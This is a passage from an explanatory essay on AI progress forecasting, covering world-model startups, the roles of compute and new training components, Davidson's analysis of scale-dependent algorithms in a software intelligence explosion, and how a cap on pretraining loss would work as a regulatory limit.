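LeCun's design, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead of every word or pixel. Before LeCun left Meta, a robot using a version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, his new company, AMI Labs, has released no model, and its chief executive calls world models complementary to language models. FutureSearch gives a 21 percent chance that a world model from AMI Labs will beat leading language models on a recognized benchmark before 2028.

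The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, compares today's general world models to GPT-2. To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they would need far more data, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text. Even if world models are the missing component, they will also need scaling.

Unreasonable Labs has produced an ambiguous result. Its system proposed a layered lattice resembling a butterfly's wing. But when two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they have no training in the field.

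Safe Superintelligence attracted the most speculation. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported rumors of a model that updates its own parameters as it reads, which would remove a limitation of current systems. An investor had said a launch was imminent. By November 25, the company had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*.

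AMI Labs and Ineffable provide almost no evidence either way so far, because they are only about a year old. LeCun has said a product might take around five years. FutureSearch's median forecast for a frontier model is 2036 for Ineffable and 2039 for AMI Labs, but it judges companies that release models by their place on a recognized index, which may miss progress in robotics. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is less sure than the founders that AI needs major new ideas. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and gives about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

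### What each view implies for a forecast

If compute drives progress, a forecaster can estimate future budgets and extend the curve. This works well until a new component arrives. Suppose someone in April 2024 had taken the score of about 127 that the best OpenAI model had then, and extended it at the earlier rate of 8 points a year. They would have predicted about 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. (This is a reconstruction, since Epoch AI estimated the 8-point rate later.)

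If new components cause jumps in capability, progress should be slow between jumps, and outsiders will struggle to predict when the next one will come. Insiders have an advantage. OpenAI's team, for example, had convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before the public saw one. Once a component is public, further gains from it are easier to forecast, because developers can enlarge the new training stage quickly only while it uses a small part of their budget.

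Someone who thinks that training environments determine abilities should forecast each subject separately and expect the fastest gains in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* gives some support to this. In mid-January 2026, its author forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time, and by early March the forecast was clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In mid-2026 the author thought this prediction had failed too, but then decided the case was more ambiguous. Both forecasts concern subjects where answers can be checked reliably. But people also measure those subjects most often, so a similar surprise elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

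### Progress when compute stays fixed

The role of scale matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software, which makes them better researchers, so progress accelerates without more chips. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of post-training improvements, examined how scale-dependent algorithms affect this scenario. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from a common estimate:

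r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In a simple model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Past measurements may overstate r because companies were also buying more compute. Davidson illustrates this with an invented mixture-of-experts design that gives a gain of 1.1x at 10^20 operations and 4x at 10^25. If a company adopted the design and then enlarged its training runs, the gain would grow. During a software intelligence explosion, the gain would stay nearly constant because compute would too.

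The size of the error depends on how companies measure their progress. Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's algorithms. In his example, which also uses invented numbers, a company trains with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026.

| Method | Compute used with 2026 algorithms | Compute needed with 2025 algorithms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the actual 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3x |
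| Hold compute at the 2025 level | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5x |

Frequent comparisons keep the error small because compute grows little between them. The error can be much larger over several years, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows. Yearly comparisons would leave out most of that growth, since the previous year's algorithms would already include the transformer.

Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small and doesn't significantly weaken the case for an explosion. It could still matter if r is near the threshold of 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5x is about 24 percent smaller than one of 3.3x, so an r of 1.5 would fall to 1.14, still above 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.91. Davidson asks companies to publish measurements to replace his invented numbers.

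Even if the measurements of past gains are correct, fixed compute could slow progress by keeping researchers from discovering designs that work only in larger training runs.

### What a limit on pretraining loss would leave free

One proposal for slowing AI development would stop companies from lowering pretraining loss below an agreed level. This limit would be very effective if pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's intelligence, but much of the progress would continue if later components add abilities of their own.

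A limit on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, better tools and memory, or teams of agents. Companies could also look for smaller networks that reach the permitted loss. These would cost less to run, so each answer could use more reasoning for the same money.

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 was an unplanned test of such a limit, because loss stayed nearly constant. Ivanov's estimate of about half the frontier's rate is a rough guide to progress in a year without a comparable new component. Progress could be faster if developers invent another training stage. But a limit would probably slow progress more the longer it lasted, because reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models.

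Reinforcement learning could be more efficient. Sutskever points out that a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score and learns anything. A value function, which estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well, could provide a signal much earlier. He thinks this would use less compute, but that developers could achieve the same results more slowly without it.

The limit would also be poorly suited to the newer companies. LeCun's models predict abstract summaries instead of text, and Silver wants to train without human data, so neither approach necessarily produces a pretraining loss on text that a regulator could measure.
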